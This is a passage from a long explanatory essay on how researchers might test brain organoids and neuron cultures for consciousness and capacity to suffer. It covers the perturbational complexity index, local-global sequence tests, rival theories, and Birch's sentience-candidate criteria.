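| Lightly sedated with propofol | 0.34–0.42 |
| Non-REM sleep | 0.18–0.28 |
| Deeply sedated or anaesthetised (three drugs) | 0.12–0.31 |
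| Locked-in syndrome (aware but almost wholly paralysed) | 0.51–0.62 |
| Minimally conscious after brain injury | 0.32–0.49 |
| Vegetative state (awake but showing no awareness) | 0.19–0.31 |

One sleeper scored 0.46 in REM sleep and reported a dream on waking. This is only one person, but a dreamer has experiences while hardly responding to the world, so this case is more like that of neurons in a dish than most of the others are.

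In a larger study, *Stratification of unresponsive patients by an independently validated index of brain complexity* (2016), Casarotto, Comanducci and colleagues chose a cut-off using a benchmark group whose state of consciousness they knew. The cut-off, usually given as 0.31, is also the highest score of any unconscious person in the 2013 data. It separated conscious from unconscious conditions in the benchmark group without error, but the researchers had chosen it to fit that group. Better evidence is that the index detected 94.7% of minimally conscious patients, who show fleeting but definite signs of awareness.

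Of 43 patients in a vegetative state, nine had high PCI scores. Casarotto and colleagues suggest that these nine may have a capacity for consciousness that their behaviour does not show. But if all 43 were unconscious, the nine were false positives and the specificity in this group was only 79%. A positive result would then multiply the odds of consciousness by only about 4.5.

Later work supports using a pulse rather than passive recording. Casarotto, Hassan and colleagues, in *Dissociations between spontaneous EEG features and the Perturbational Complexity Index*, found that PCI indicated a capacity for consciousness in every minimally conscious patient they tested, although ordinary EEG could be misleading. *General Anesthesia Disrupts Complex Cortical Dynamics in Response to Intracranial Electrical Stimulation* reports that the measure also works in rats, whose scores fell sharply under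 anaesthesia.

### From the scalp to a slice of cortex

In 2018 the philosopher Andrea Lavazza and Marcello Massimini, a neurophysiologist who helped to lead the work on PCI, proposed adapting it to organoids. *‘Consciousnessoids’* (Lavazza, 2021) describes a possible version. Flashes of light would replace the magnetic pulse, and researchers would genetically alter the neurons to respond to light. Calcium imaging, which shows active cells under a microscope, would replace the EEG. To choose a cut-off, researchers would first test human adults in different states, then newborns, other primates, rodents and finally organoids.

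Lavazza expects negative results to be useful too, since testing organoids at successive stages of growth might show when consciousness appears. But calibrating the index on conscious organoids would raise an ethical problem. Lavazza (2020), in *Human cerebral organoids and consciousness*, had already argued that researchers should not experiment on organoids to study consciousness, because they would be treating something with moral status merely as a means.

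A biological computer already has most of the equipment for a cruder version of this measurement. One electrode delivers the pulse and the others record the response. Because the electrodes sit against the tissue, researchers don't need to estimate where the signal came from.

In *Bistability, Causality, and Complexity in Cortical Networks*, D'Andola, Rebollo and colleagues (2017) measured how slices of ferret visual cortex respond to a pulse. Each slice was 0.4 millimetres thick and had 16 recording electrodes. Left alone, the tissue falls into a slow rhythm like that of deep sleep, in which the neurons fire and then go silent together. After a pulse, the neurons responded and then fell silent, which cut the response short, and the score was low. The team then added noradrenaline, which the waking brain releases, and carbachol, which imitates another of the brain's chemical signals. The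 silences became weaker and the score rose. A drug that simply made the neurons more excitable had a smaller effect.

The same silence may explain why many patients score low. *Sleep-like cortical OFF-periods disrupt causality and complexity in the brain* describes several ways in which a magnetic pulse could push an injured cortex into a brief pause, whatever its EEG looked like beforehand. Cultures also tend towards slow, synchronised bursts, so an untreated dish might score low because the tissue is in a sleep-like state, even if it is capable of a more complex response.

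Barbero-Castillo, Mateos-Aparicio and colleagues (2021), in *Impact of GABAA and GABAB Inhibition on Cortical Dynamics and Perturbational Complexity*, compared the two states in 20 more ferret slices. The average score was 0.103 in the slow rhythm and 0.141 in a wake-like state. When they gradually blocked the signals with which neurons inhibit one another, firing became stronger and more synchronised, and almost epileptic in some slices. The score fell, which shows that the index does not simply measure how active the tissue is.

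Slices keep the wiring of the brain they came from, but neurons in flat cultures have to form new connections, which makes the cultures a closer model of the machines on sale. In *Spontaneous and Perturbational Complexity in Cortical Cultures* (2021), Colombi, Nieus and colleagues tested nine cultures of rat neurons on chips with 59 electrodes, the same number as the CL1. They gave 120 pulses at each of two sites, one every five seconds, which is too slow to train the network. Then they added carbachol and repeated the test.

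By one measure, the complexity of the cultures' spontaneous activity more than doubled, but PCI rose by only 22%. When the team left out one peculiar culture, the rise was 11% and not statistically significant. By comparison, the team cites rises of about 80% in slices given wake-like chemistry and about 100% in people going from deep sleep to wakefulness. They propose that carbachol made the neurons fire more independently, which looks complex in a passive recording, but that the cultures lacked the loops and local structure needed for a complex chain of effects. They acknowledge that carbachol alone may not imitate wakefulness well enough.

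This experiment is good evidence for using a pulse. If Colombi and colleagues had only recorded the cultures without sending a pulse, they would have seen a large rise in complexity and might have drawn the wrong conclusion about how the neurons were interacting.

### What organoids do when stimulated

As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a PCI for an organoid. Several groups have stimulated organoids and mapped the responses, mostly to find reliable ways of sending them input. Liu, Philamore and Ward–Cherrier (2025), in *Encoding Tactile Stimuli for Braille Recognition with Organoids*, varied the number, strength, length and timing of pulses and measured the spikes that followed. They wanted to convert signals from a touch sensor into stimulation so that an organoid could help classify them as Braille letters. Acha, George and colleagues, in *Neuromodulation in neural organoids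 with shell MEAs*, also consider a reliable relationship between stimulation and response essential for computing with organoids. *Stem cell-derived brain organoids for controlled studies of transcranial neuromodulation* reports changes in the rhythms of organoids that researchers placed inside a human skull and stimulated with focused ultrasound instead of electricity.

*Electrical stimulation elicits space- and parameter-dependent spiking responses in human cortical organoids*, a 2025 preprint, is the most informative of these studies for PCI. It reports recordings from 417 neurons in seven organoids. After a pulse, 39% of the neurons fired more, 12% fired less and 17% did some of each, which leaves about a third with no clear response. The responses lasted 100 milliseconds on average and were strongest near the electrode. Oddly, stronger and longer pulses went with smaller responses. The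 organoids lacked the later wave of firing that adult brains show about 200 milliseconds after a pulse.

On the face of it, this looks more like a brain with a low PCI than a high one. In Casali and colleagues' volunteers, the score of an awake brain kept climbing well after the first 100 milliseconds, whereas that of an unconscious brain levelled off at about that point. But an organoid is a few millimetres across and its neurons are immature, so nobody knows how long a complex response in one should last. The preprint suggests that the late wave may require mature neurons or connections between brain areas. Researchers could test the second possibility with an assembloid.

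The data needed for a first PCI score may already exist. PCI requires repeated pulses and simultaneous recordings from many places, and the mapping experiments produce both. According to the preprint, the average response became stable within 26 pulses.

### What a score from a dish would mean

The human cut-off of 0.31 would be useless for neurons in a dish. Ferret slices in their wake-like state averaged 0.141, while one flat rat culture reached 0.35 after carbachol. By that cut-off, the culture would count as conscious but the slices of real cortex would not.

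A likelier explanation is that the numbers are not comparable. The table for a human brain has about 3,000 rows, while the tables for slices had 16 and those for cultures had 60. D'Andola and colleagues also set a much stricter standard for a significant response than Colombi and colleagues did, which changes which entries are 1s. The number of pulses also affects the result. Barbero-Castillo and colleagues got an average of 0.092 from a set of slices with 15 pulses and 0.085 with 60. Colombi and colleagues warn that values from slices, let alone cultures, cannot be compared with those from people. *State-dependent brain responsiveness, from local circuits to the whole brain* (2025), a review, likewise states that the adapted versions "cannot infer consciousness directly".

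Researchers could avoid part of this problem by comparing the same tissue before and after a drug, or at different ages. They would learn whether its neurons had begun to interact in a more complex way, but without reports they could not link the change to experience.

PCI is also a poor substitute for Φ. *A Compression-Complexity Measure of Integrated Information* (2016) describes a gap between PCI and IIT and proposes a different measure to bridge it. Results from Barbero-Castillo and colleagues show how wide the gap is. They simulated a network of 2,500 neurons on a computer and calculated its PCI the same way they had for living slices. The simulation scored 0.08 in the slow rhythm and 0.14 in the wake-like state, nearly the same as the slices. According to IIT, a simulation on an ordinary computer has almost none of the integrated information of the tissue it imitates. PCI does not distinguish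 the two because it depends only on the pattern of responses, not on what physically produces it.

A second mismatch is that PCI is read against a cut-off, whereas under IIT consciousness comes in degrees and even a very simple system can have a little. The cut-off helps a doctor judge whether a patient resembles a waking person, but nothing in the theory implies that experience stops at 0.31 or at any other score above zero. A company therefore couldn't cite IIT and a low PCI as proof that its cultures feel nothing.

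IIT is disputed. In 2014 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson showed that a large, regular grid of simple logic gates could have a higher Φ than a human brain, despite doing nothing anyone would call intelligent. He took this to refute the theory. Tononi accepted the result but disagreed that it refuted IIT. He replied that intuitions about which things are conscious are unreliable, and that areas at the back of the human cortex are also arranged like grids. He thinks this arrangement may be why people experience space as extended, as when they stare at a blank wall.

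Tononi's reply is consistent, but it makes the theory harder to apply to neurons in a dish. If a grid of logic gates can be conscious, we learn little about what an organoid has in common with people by concluding that it is conscious. Critics can also fairly ask what could count against the theory if this case does not.

In September 2023, more than 100 researchers signed an open letter calling IIT pseudoscience. They were reacting to press coverage that treated it as a leading theory after the first results of an experiment that tested it against global neuronal workspace theory. The signatories argued that nobody had tested IIT's central claims. They objected that it implies that organoids and very early fetuses are likely to be conscious, and worried about the effect on policy if the public came to see it as established. Some researchers who reject IIT thought that "pseudoscience" went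 too far. In a 2025 exchange in *Nature Neuroscience*, Tononi and other supporters replied that their critics were assuming that consciousness is a kind of computation, which IIT denies. They also maintain that the theory makes testable predictions, and they count the success of PCI in its favour.

That last argument supports the theory less than it might seem to. Supporters of other theories can also accept that a complex response to a pulse accompanies consciousness in human brains, which is what PCI tests. For example, a global workspace that broadcasts information across the brain should also respond to a pulse in a widespread and varied way. The human results don't favour Φ over these alternatives, and they provide no evidence about grids.

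The perturbational complexity index (PCI) would still be useful in hospitals if integrated information theory (IIT) turned out to be false, because patients' reports back it up. An organoid in a dish can't give reports, so the main reason to connect its complex response with experience is the theory. If the organoid's score climbed as it matured, a supporter of IIT would have reason for concern, but someone who rejects the theory could accept the measurement and conclude only that the organoid's wiring had become more like a brain's.

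## The case for testing what a network can notice and learn

Many researchers who reject integrated information theory think consciousness depends on what a system does with information. They consider a complex response to a pulse indirect evidence at best. They would rather give the tissue a pattern to learn, break the pattern, and see whether the tissue responds to the change.

On 11 November 2026, Lucia Melloni, a neuroscientist at Ruhr University Bochum, and Stanislas Dehaene of the Collège de France published, in a special issue of the journal *Neuron*, eight tests of this kind for organoids. Dehaene is one of the main developers of global neuronal workspace theory (GNWT). The tests build on a listening experiment that he and his colleagues also used with brain-injured patients.

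### Consciousness as shared information

Supporters of GNWT start from how much the brain does unconsciously. If a word appears for about 30 milliseconds between two meaningless patterns, people usually report seeing no word. Their visual cortex still processes it, and they respond slightly faster if the same word then appears in plain view.

According to the theory, many specialised processes, such as recognising a face or planning a step, run side by side without consciousness. Neurons with long axons, which are most common in the frontal and parietal cortex, connect these processes. These neurons can carry very little at once, so pieces of information compete for them. The neurons amplify the winning information and keep it active, so the person can remember it, reason about it or describe it. Supporters of the theory hold that being conscious of something is simply having it available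 in this way.

They also predict what the transition should look like. As a stimulus gets stronger, the early response in sensory cortex grows gradually. But about 300 milliseconds after the stimulus, activity either dies away or jumps and sustains itself across much of the brain. Dehaene and colleagues call this jump "ignition".

In 2017 Dehaene, Hakwan Lau and Sid Kouider argued that consciousness consists of particular computations, whatever hardware carries them out. A supporter of IIT would deny this, but if Dehaene and his colleagues are right, experimenters can learn whether a network in a dish is conscious by testing whether it performs those computations.

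### The local-global test

Suppose someone hears "ba ba ba ba bu". The last syllable is a local deviation because it differs from the four before it, and the auditory cortex reacts within about 150 milliseconds. If the whole sequence then repeats for several minutes, the listener comes to expect the "bu". The listener is now surprised by "ba ba ba ba ba", a global deviation, even though its syllables are all the same. To notice it, the brain has to compare the sequence with others heard several seconds earlier.

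Tristan Bekinschtein, Dehaene and colleagues published the test in 2009, using tones instead of syllables. Each sequence had five tones, 150 milliseconds apart. One sequence made up 80% of a block and another made up 20%, and the two swapped roles in other blocks.

| Frequent sequence | Rare sequence | Does the rare sequence contain a local deviation? |
|---|---|---|
| ba ba ba ba ba | ba ba ba ba bu | Yes |
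| ba ba ba ba bu | ba ba ba ba ba | No |

The volunteers' brains responded to local deviations whether or not they were paying attention, even while they were busy with a visual task. The response to global deviations came later, spread over much of the cortex, and appeared only in volunteers who were attending to the tones and had noticed the deviations. The team also recorded eight patients who could not communicate, and found the global response only in those whom doctors judged to be conscious.

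In 2011 the same group reported on 22 patients in a vegetative state. Two showed the global response, and both gave clear behavioural signs of consciousness within four days. A test for unresponsive patients needs this kind of check against recovery, though two patients are very few.

A larger study in 2013 was less encouraging. Jean-Rémi King and colleagues trained software to detect each person's pattern of response and applied it to recordings from 104 patients. About 60% of the recordings showed a local response, regardless of the patient's state. The global response appeared in 14% of recordings from vegetative patients, 31% from minimally conscious patients and 52% from conscious ones.

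If all the vegetative patients were unconscious, the specificity was 86%. If we take the 52% as the sensitivity, a positive result multiplies the odds of consciousness by 0.52/0.14, or about 3.7, and a negative result multiplies them by 0.48/0.86, or about 0.56. For a system that starts with a 0.1% chance of being conscious, a pass would raise the chance to about 0.37% and a failure would lower it to about 0.06%. Two of the vegetative patients recovered, so some of them were probably conscious and the true specificity may be higher. But the sensitivity is poor in any case. PCI detected about 95% of minimally conscious patients, while the global response appeared in fewer than a third of their recordings.

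Healthy people can fail too. In 2015, Melanie Strauss, Dehaene and colleagues found that the global response vanished when volunteers fell asleep, including in REM sleep, when people often dream. In 2018, Kirill Nourski and colleagues recorded from electrodes inside the heads of six surgical patients as propofol took effect. The global response was already much weaker when the patients were sedated but could still answer. The local response disappeared outside the auditory cortex at about the point they lost consciousness, so the group suggested it might be the better marker.

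### Eight tests for an organoid

Melloni does not believe that present organoids are conscious. But in *Wie man testen kann, ob Gehirn-Organoide Bewusstsein besitzen*, a news item from her university (Weiler, 2026), she says that the technology is developing so fast that conscious organoids are conceivable in future, and that researchers should therefore work out now how to test for consciousness.

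The most detailed press account is *Neuron*, a Russian news report from 5-tv.ru. The tests use electrical pulses instead of sounds. The experimenter repeats a sequence of pulses, then changes the order, while instruments record the cells' electrical activity. The eight tests differ in difficulty, and each requires a certain complexity of processing. Melloni and Dehaene are especially interested in whether the tissue can respond when a pulse it had come to expect is missing, as well as when a new one arrives.

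Passing one test would show that the tissue can do one kind of processing. Characteristic responses on several tests could justify a closer study of an organoid's cognitive abilities. Melloni and Dehaene do not claim that organoids can think, have emotions or be aware of their own existence. Melloni also distinguishes the response of nerve tissue from a subjective feeling.

Testing what a network can notice and learn is a more cautious proposal than some headlines suggested, and it has an advantage over looking for responses that resemble a person's. Lavazza, for example, once suggested shining light of different colours on light-sensitive organoids and comparing their activity with infants' colour preferences, though he accepted that a match would not confirm consciousness. In the local-global design, the same sequence is common in one block and rare in another, so the experimenter can compare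 the tissue's own responses across blocks instead of comparing them with an infant's.

The other advantage is that the tissue has to learn something. Nothing in an organoid's past would lead it to expect four pulses at one electrode and then a pulse at another. If it responds differently after repeated exposure to that sequence, the change must have happened during the experiment. The software also does not need to turn the firing into a command, so it cannot do the learning in place of the neurons, as it did with Mario Kart.

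Melloni and Dehaene could also have drawn on older evidence that some learning goes with awareness in people. In a separate 2009 study, Bekinschtein and colleagues played unresponsive patients a tone and, after a silent gap, blew a puff of air at the eye. With such a gap, healthy people usually learn to anticipate the puff only if they realise that the tone predicts it. Some of the patients learned to anticipate it, but people under propofol did not. The patients who learned more tended to recover better.

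### What a dish could do without expecting anything

Neurons can easily produce a "surprise" response without any expectation. Suppose a pulse at electrode A stands for "ba" and a pulse at electrode B stands for "bu". After four pulses at A, the synapses around A have partly weakened, while those around B have not. That difference alone may explain a stronger response to the final pulse in AAAAB. In 2003 Danny Eytan, Naama Brenner and Shimon Marom stimulated cultures of rat neurons often at one site and rarely at another. The neurons responded less and less to the frequent pulses and more strongly to the rare ones, and the team traced both effects to changes in synaptic transmission. Ordinary flat cultures can therefore pass the easiest kind of novelty test.

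The global comparison removes much but not all of this problem. If 80 of 100 sequences are AAAAB and 20 are AAAAA, electrode B delivers 80 pulses. When the proportions are reversed, it delivers 20. The synapses around B then have, on average, four times as long to recover between pulses, so they may respond more strongly to AAAAB when it is rare, even if the tissue has learned nothing about sequences.

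AAAAA is the safer sequence to compare because electrode A delivers 420 pulses in the block where AAAAA is rare and 480 in the block where it is frequent, a difference of only 12.5%. Experimenters could remove this difference by adding pulses between sequences until both electrodes had delivered the same number in each block. If the tissue still responded to the rare AAAAA, that would be fairly good evidence that it had stored something about the sequence as a whole.

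A missing pulse seems an even cleaner test, because no electrode fires and no fresh synapse can cause the response. In 2011, Catherine Wacongne, Dehaene and colleagues tested people this way by leaving out the fifth tone of a sequence. The response to the missing tone was larger when listeners had expected it to differ from the earlier tones than when they had expected a repeat. Their brains apparently predicted both that a tone would come and which tone it would be.

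Unfortunately, a retina can respond to a missing stimulus, and almost nobody thinks that a retina on a chip is conscious. In 2007 Greg Schwartz and colleagues placed retinas from salamanders and mice on electrode arrays, much as in a neural computing system, and flashed a light at regular intervals. When they left out a flash, some of the cells fired, and the timing of this burst shifted with the rhythm of the flashes.

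Organoids might do the same for an even more mundane reason. According to Boyd, they produce theta oscillations, rhythms of about 4 to 8 cycles a second, without any stimulation. The tones in the 2009 test came about 6.7 times a second, within that range. If the tissue's own rhythm synchronized with regular pulses, it would continue for a beat or two after the pulses stopped and look like a response to the missing pulse.

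To solve these problems, experimenters could vary the intervals between the pulses so that only their order was predictable. They could also check, as Wacongne and colleagues did, whether the response to a missing pulse depends on which pulse should have come. A rhythm alone could not produce that difference. A dish that passed with these controls would have learned an abstract rule about a sequence, which would be impressive whether or not it felt anything.

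### Whether noticing requires consciousness

Even a genuine response to a broken global pattern is evidence of consciousness only if unconscious systems seldom produce one. In 2015 Athina Tzovara and colleagues tested 24 patients in a coma after their brains had been deprived of oxygen. Software that decoded recordings of their brain activity distinguished common sequences from rare ones in 10 patients, including five who were sedated, cooled and impossible to rouse. Lionel Naccache and several others who had worked on the original test replied that the software might have picked up simpler statistical regularities than the global rule.

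The reply is plausible, for the same reasons that apply to synapses in a dish. In practice, though, whether a recording contains the global response depends on how researchers analyse it. Software sensitive enough to find a faint response in a damaged brain may also pick up signals unrelated to consciousness. An organoid's responses will be at least as faint as a patient's and less familiar to researchers.

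Neither learning nor passing a local-global test is a safe sign of experience. In the 1990s James Grau's laboratory cut the spinal cords of rats and shocked a hind leg whenever it dropped. The cord below the cut, which had no connection to the brain, learned to keep the leg up. A short computer program could pass a local-global test without a mistake by counting sequences and flagging the rare ones.

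Hakwan Lau, who wrote the 2017 paper with Dehaene, published a more general criticism with other colleagues in *Neuron* in 2026, about the experiments behind the leading theories. The Brighter Side's *As AI systems evolve could they really become conscious?* describes the argument. In a typical experiment, researchers compare trials in which a volunteer sees an image with trials in which the volunteer misses it. To make people miss the image, they show it very faintly, follow it quickly with another image, or show a different image to each eye. All of these can also weaken the brain's processing of the image. A difference in brain activity between the two kinds of trial may therefore show how well the brain processed the image rather than whether the person experienced it.

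For a volunteer in a laboratory, the two usually go together, so confusing them does little harm. But one might occur without the other in an organoid, which is among the cases Lau's team mentions. The team argues that current methods may not measure experience, not that organoids lack it.

The local-global test is open to the same criticism. A volunteer who notices a rare sequence is conscious of it, but also pays attention to it, remembers it and perhaps counts it. Michael Pitts and others have found that the late wave in a person's EEG can disappear when the person clearly sees something irrelevant to their task. The wave may therefore reflect what people do with an experience after having it.

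Claire Sergent and colleagues answered part of this criticism in 2021. They played volunteers faint sounds buried in noise. Even when the volunteers had no task, their brain activity fell into one of two patterns from about 250 milliseconds after a sound, either a sustained response or none. When the researchers occasionally interrupted to ask what the volunteers were hearing, the sustained response predicted the answer. This is good evidence that ignition does not depend on the need to report.

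A sudden, all-or-none response would still prove little in a dish. Cultured neurons are prone to bursts that spread through the whole network once they start, so a weak pulse may set off either a full burst or almost nothing, which looks a lot like ignition. To count as a broadcast, the burst would have to carry information about which sequence had arrived, and other parts of the network would have to use that information.

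Experimenters could test for this directly by training one region of an assembloid to respond to a pattern, then checking whether a different region, trained on another task, could use the pattern without further training. This test would be much harder to pass than an odd-one-out test. It would also come closer to what GNWT requires, because a workspace must broadcast information to other systems. The short computer program would fail it because it does only one thing.

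Even that would not persuade critics from the IIT side. Boly (2026), in *Human consciousness and cognition go hand in hand*, accepts that the two occur together in people but argues that they need different types of explanation. If so, a dish that shared information widely would have shown cognition, but whether it had experiences would remain an open question. A supporter of GNWT can reply that nobody has identified what is left to explain once a system can attend to something, remember it and act on it. A better-designed sequence of pulses won't settle this, because the two sides disagree about what consciousness is.

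### What a failure would show

If an organoid fails all eight tests, people who accept GNWT have some reason to conclude that it is not conscious, while those who reject the theory learn only that it handles sequences poorly.

GNWT has had mixed results. Melloni helped run the large experiment that set it against IIT, and Reiriz Martinez (2025), in *Rethinking consciousness*, reported that the results challenged core assumptions of both theories. If tests based on GNWT provided no evidence under other theories, a laboratory with 50% credence in GNWT could lower its estimate of the chance that a network has experience by at most about half, even if the network failed completely. An estimate of 1 in 1,000 would fall to about 1 in 2,000.

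Even if GNWT were true, failing the local-global test would be imperfect evidence that a culture lacks experience. Dreamers also fail the test, and a supporter of the theory would say that this is because the dream occupies their workspace. The test therefore shows whether a particular stimulus reached the workspace, and a culture could have a workspace that the pulses don't reach. Cultures are active all the time without any input, and nobody knows what that activity amounts to, so this is possible, though odd to imagine of something with no senses and no past. A failure may also have a technical cause, such as pulses that are too weak or too fast for immature neurons, or electrodes that miss the response.

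### Looking for the circuits instead

A researcher can avoid some of these problems by examining how the tissue is built. *Theoretical Neurobiology of Consciousness Applied to Human Cerebral Organoids* (Owen, Huang, Duclos and colleagues, 2023) compares organoids with unresponsive patients. Neurologists can check whether a patient's damaged brain still has the mechanisms that consciousness requires according to a given theory. Owen and colleagues propose doing the same with organoids, and consider which structures and functions would indicate a capacity for consciousness under three theories.

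One of these theories is GNWT, and a researcher who accepts it would look for separate specialised regions and for neurons with long axons connecting them. In a human brain, much of this long-range signalling runs between the cortex and the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain. Under IIT, dense local loops matter more than long-range connections, and a cortex-like sheet of tissue might be enough. The remaining theory is the temporal circuit hypothesis, which Zirui Huang and Anthony Hudetz, two members of the group, helped to develop. They found in brain scans that the large-scale networks of a conscious brain become active in a recurring order, and that some networks drop out of this cycle in unconscious people. A single organoid that resembles one patch of cortex has no such networks.

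Checking for structures is cheaper than training the tissue, and laboratories can do much of it with a microscope after an experiment has ended. Sleep doesn't affect the result, because a sleeping brain keeps its wiring. But a brain under deep anaesthesia also has all the right connections, and it has no experience, so checking structure can establish only that the tissue could be conscious in the right state.

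A missing brain structure rules out consciousness by itself only if the theory requires that structure, rather than the job it does in people. If consciousness requires loops between thalamus and cortex, a flat culture of cortical neurons cannot be conscious, and no recordings are needed to show this. But Dehaene's argument that hardware doesn't matter suggests that the theory requires only the job. In that case, a culture that shared information by some other route would qualify without a thalamus.

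The absence may not last, either. In 2019 a group at Yale fused organoids resembling thalamus with others resembling cortex, and axons grew between them in both directions. Wood and colleagues think the barriers of size and complexity are eroding in general. Starr (2026), in *Scientists Connected 3 Human Mini-Brains in a Dish*, reports on three joined organoids that learned something the others could not. A list of required circuits is therefore most useful as a warning system, which laboratories could use to decide which combinations of tissue to test before building them in large numbers.

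### Experience that never reaches a workspace

GNWT is a global theory because it ties consciousness to activity across the brain. Other researchers hold local theories, in which a small part of the brain can produce experience by itself.

The neuroscientist Victor Lamme thinks that seeing something takes two steps. Signals first sweep forward from the eye through the visual cortex, and this step is unconscious. Later stages then send signals back to earlier ones. Lamme thinks this feedback is enough for experience, even if no signal reaches the front of the brain and the person could not report it. Semir Zeki goes further and proposes that each specialised visual area has a small consciousness of its own. He points to an experiment in which people perceived a change in an object's colour roughly 80 milliseconds before a change in its movement, although both happened together.

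The best-known evidence for experience beyond the workspace comes from George Sperling, who in 1960 flashed 12 letters in three rows for a twentieth of a second. People felt that they had seen all the letters but could name only about four. When they heard a tone just after the letters disappeared, indicating which row to name, they could name about three of the four letters in that row, whichever it was. Around nine of the 12 letters must therefore have been available for a moment. The philosopher Ned Block concludes that people experience more than they can get into the workspace.

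Supporters of GNWT explain the same result differently. They say that people consciously see a few letters and have a vague impression of the rest, and that the tone selects which of the unconscious traces becomes conscious. Sperling's data fit both accounts because he could only learn about the letters that people reported.

In 2011, Michael Cohen and Daniel Dennett argued against local theories by imagining a surgeon who disconnects a person's colour area from the rest of the brain while leaving its activity intact. The person would say that they saw no colour. A supporter of a local theory would have to insist that there was still an experience of colour, though nobody, including the patient, could ever detect it. Cohen and Dennett conclude that science cannot test such theories.

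An organoid is nearly the same as the piece of cortex they imagine, except that it was never part of anyone's brain. The argument may be right about what scientists can test, but it gives no reason to think that the isolated tissue feels nothing. A patient's denial of seeing the colour comes from the parts of the brain that control speech, and these would produce the same denial whether or not the severed area had an experience.

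If a local theory is correct, an organoid could fail every test of global sharing and still have simple experiences, so the easier tests would deserve more attention than their place in the sequence suggests. When Strauss and colleagues tested sleeping people, the response to a local deviation remained, but the part that reflected a failed prediction disappeared. This is roughly what we would expect if predictions depend on feedback and feedback matters for experience. A laboratory that tests an organoid should therefore publish its responses at every level of difficulty. Dehaene would consider a culture unconscious if it predicted the next pulse but never learned the longer pattern, while Lamme would want to know whether the prediction relied on feedback.

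## The case for testing the capacity to suffer

Lamme's theory allows that a network could have simple experiences, such as a faint impression of brightness. That network could still be unable to suffer. Most people's main concern about biological computers is that they might suffer, so some philosophers want researchers to look first for valence, the quality that makes an experience feel good or bad.

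The tests described so far are little help in determining valence, or whether an experience feels good or bad. A person in agony and a person enjoying a concert would both have a high perturbational complexity index (PCI), and both could notice a broken pattern of tones. Evidence of valence has to come from elsewhere, and the most detailed proposals take it from brain anatomy and animal welfare research.

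### Sentience candidates

Jonathan Birch, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, has worked on the same problem in crabs, octopuses and insects. In *When is a brain organoid a sentience candidate?* (Birch, 2024), he offers a way to decide when an organoid deserves precautions without first settling which theory of consciousness is true.

Scientists disagree about which parts of a brain produce feeling. The main candidates are the neocortex (the layered outer sheet of a mammal's brain) and the midbrain (the top of the brainstem). Birch thinks scientists could still agree on a list of positions that the evidence leaves open, and his list runs from the narrowest view to the widest.

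| What sentience requires | Which animals could have it |
|---|---|
| Mechanisms found only in primates, such as parts of the prefrontal cortex | Primates |
| The neocortex | Mammals |
| The neocortex, or another structure that does the same job | Mammals, birds and perhaps others |
| Circuits below the cortex, centred on the midbrain | Vertebrates |
| Those circuits, or another structure that does the same job | Vertebrates, insects and perhaps others |

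Birch places both global neuronal workspace theory (GNWT) and Lamme's theory in the middle row. He leaves out the view that feeling requires language, because people who temporarily lose language after a brain injury can often describe later what they experienced without it. He also leaves out the view that a spinal cord can feel by itself.

Birch calls a system a sentience candidate if the evidence meets two conditions. It must make sentience a realistic possibility that would be irresponsible to ignore in decisions affecting the system, and it must be detailed enough for people to identify what might harm the system and design precautions. One credible position that implies sentience can be enough, so a regulator does not have to decide which position in the table is correct.

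Birch derives a "brainstem rule" for organoids. An organoid becomes a sentience candidate if it develops or connects to a working brainstem that regulates arousal and produces sleep-wake cycles. An artificial substitute for the brainstem would also count. Size is irrelevant, since Birch considers bees sentience candidates and they have only about a million neurons.

People with opposed theories can accept this rule for different reasons. Some think circuits in the midbrain generate feeling. Others think the brainstem only keeps the cortex running and contributes nothing to the experience itself. Both groups agree that a person whose brainstem has irreversibly stopped working feels nothing, which is why doctors may take organs from registered donors in that condition.

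The cortical organoids that Birch considered have no brainstem and, as far as he knew, no sleep-wake cycles, so he does not count them as candidates for sentience. But one group's organoids grew optic vesicles, which are the structures that develop into eyes. Another group placed organoids next to a mouse's spinal cord, and the organoids grew connections into it and made the attached muscle contract. Birch can imagine someone doing the same with a whole mouse brainstem.

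The rule is more useful for identifying sentience candidates than for ruling them out, because Birch offers it as a sufficient condition. Tissue without a brainstem could still become a candidate by another route. It may also be hard to say what counts as a substitute for a brainstem. The ferret slices in the PCI experiments had none, but noradrenaline and carbachol replaced part of its function and put the slices in a wake-like state. A company that gave its cultures such chemicals on a daily schedule to keep them responsive might unintentionally create a crude artificial brainstem.

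Birch's approach is not neutral between all theories either. He calls the full version of integrated information theory (IIT) too speculative to guide policy, partly because it would attribute some form of consciousness even to kidney organoids. Someone who accepts IIT will object that he has excluded their view from the start. But IIT's supporters have not yet offered a theory of valence, so even if IIT were included, a laboratory could not use it to determine which organoids could suffer.

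### What could feel good or bad to an organoid

In *The welfare of brain organoids* (2023), the philosophers Heather Browning and Walter Veit see good reason to think that organoids may eventually be sentient, by which they mean capable of any experience. They set aside when that might happen and ask what would be good or bad for such an organoid. Because an organoid might have sensations that are neither pleasant nor unpleasant, they look for evidence beyond sentience and suggest three signs of valence in particular.

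One sign of valence is a set of circuits like the one that becomes active in the human brain during many different kinds of pleasure. Browning and Veit think that human tissue would need something similar. Another sign is the presence of dopamine and serotonin. Finding them proves little because they do many jobs in the brain, but valence is unlikely in tissue that lacks them. Organoids have already produced the precursors of midbrain dopamine neurons. The third sign is an ability to learn from reward and punishment, which Browning and Veit count as evidence of valence only in an organoid that is already a plausible candidate for consciousness.

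The anatomical and chemical signs are more useful for ruling valence out than for confirming it, and they are inexpensive to check. For example, a culture made only of cortical neurons has no dopamine cells, because in a brain those cells lie below the cortex and send their axons up to it.

Even an organoid with valence would probably have few kinds of feeling. Hunger, for example, depends on signals from the gut and hormones in the blood. According to the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett, people construct most of their emotions from what they learn in a culture, and an organoid cannot learn from a culture. The neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp thought that mammals inherit seven basic emotional systems, including fear, rage and play. Browning and Veit recommend looking for basic feelings like these.

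Cutting an organoid would probably not hurt it, because brain tissue has no nociceptors, the sensory neurons that detect damage. But people who have lost a limb often feel pain in the missing limb. Birch and Browning and Veit therefore take seriously the possibility that an organoid could develop a pain pathway that becomes active without any injury.

### Whether feeling arises in the brainstem or the cortex

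How much we should worry about a dish of cortical neurons depends on where in the brain feeling arises. Birch points out that people who think it arises in the midbrain usually attribute feeling to many animals, but have the least reason to worry about a cortical organoid. People who think it arises in the cortex are often sceptical that fish feel, but have more reason to worry about an organoid because it contains the tissue they consider important.

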